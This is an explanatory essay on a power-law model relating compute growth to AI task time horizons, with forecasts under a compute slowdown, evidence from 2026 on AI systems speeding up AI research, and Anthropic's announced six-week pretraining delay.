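From 2019 to 2025, both compute and time horizons grew at constant rates. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that H follows a power law, H ∝ (A × C)^γ. If training and experiments each take a constant share of total compute, everything grows in proportion:

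growth rate of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Estimates of 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β imply that the time horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as compute on a logarithmic scale. Time horizons would then double about every 7 months if compute grows fourfold a year, and about every 14 months if it grows twofold.

One forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, which slows around 2028. Models would then reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend had continued. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder goals because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown.

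The team tested the power law on models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the methods stay the same and only the compute changes. One common slope explained 91 percent of the variation in time horizons within each group of results, and 95 percent after a correction for models trained on too much or too little text. But the largest models fell somewhat below the line. If that flattening is real, the delays would be much longer, with a week-long time horizon arriving seven years late instead of two.

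In 2026, time horizons instead began to double every 3.6 months. Under the model, that would require compute to grow about 13-fold a year, several times faster than it grew at OpenAI or Anthropic. If the new pace continued from the best public result of 27 hours, AI models would reach a time horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, around September 2027. Either the link between compute and time horizons changed when developers scaled up reinforcement learning, or something the model leaves out was speeding up progress.

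### AI that does AI research

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately leave out the possibility that AI improves itself mainly through better software. If AI models can do the work of researchers, better models find better methods, which produce still better models, without any new chips. Some researchers call the extreme case a software-only singularity. This feedback cannot occur in the main version of their model, where compute is the only limit on the search for better methods.

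An appendix adds research labor, which gets about two thirds of the weight in the search for better methods, with compute getting the rest. If the staff grows 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's has, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50. The result changes more if AI adds to the labor. The table applies the appendix's formula to two growth rates for each input. The tenfold rate is hypothetical and assumes that AI does much of the work.

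| Growth in compute | Growth in research labor | Time horizons double every |
|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 1.6× a year | 8.6 months |
| 4× | 10× | 5.6 months |
| 1.4× | 1.6× | 25 months |
| 1.4× | 10× | 9.6 months |

If labor can always make up for missing compute, as the formula assumes, then with enough AI labor, progress after a severe compute slowdown would be nearly as fast as it was before the slowdown with human researchers alone. A million more researchers would help much less if they couldn't test their ideas without large experiments.

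Some evidence from 2026 suggests that AI labor already matters to AI research. METR concluded that AI doing research was probably behind most of the recent speedup at Anthropic. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the automated research intern he had wanted. Latent.Space's own testers found that it could help choose and train models, label data and debug whole systems. Claude Fable 5.2 then beat GPT-6 Astra's two-month-old record on the Epoch Capabilities Index by five points.

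Other evidence is less favorable. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Claude Fable 5.2's score is a single data point. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup of its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. A month later, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu seemed to take a different view, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

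METR's assessment is the strongest evidence that AI labor has weakened the link between compute and progress, but it covers only Anthropic. Anthropic's compute was growing quickly at the time, so the assessment can't show what would happen if compute growth slowed. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that progress could plausibly slow, continue or accelerate dramatically by 2030. Evidence since then has made an early slowdown less likely but hasn't ruled it out.

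Developers can also choose to train less. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and its competitors kept training. The slowdown modeled by Whitfill and colleagues has a much larger effect because it lasts for years and reduces the compute for experiments as well as training.
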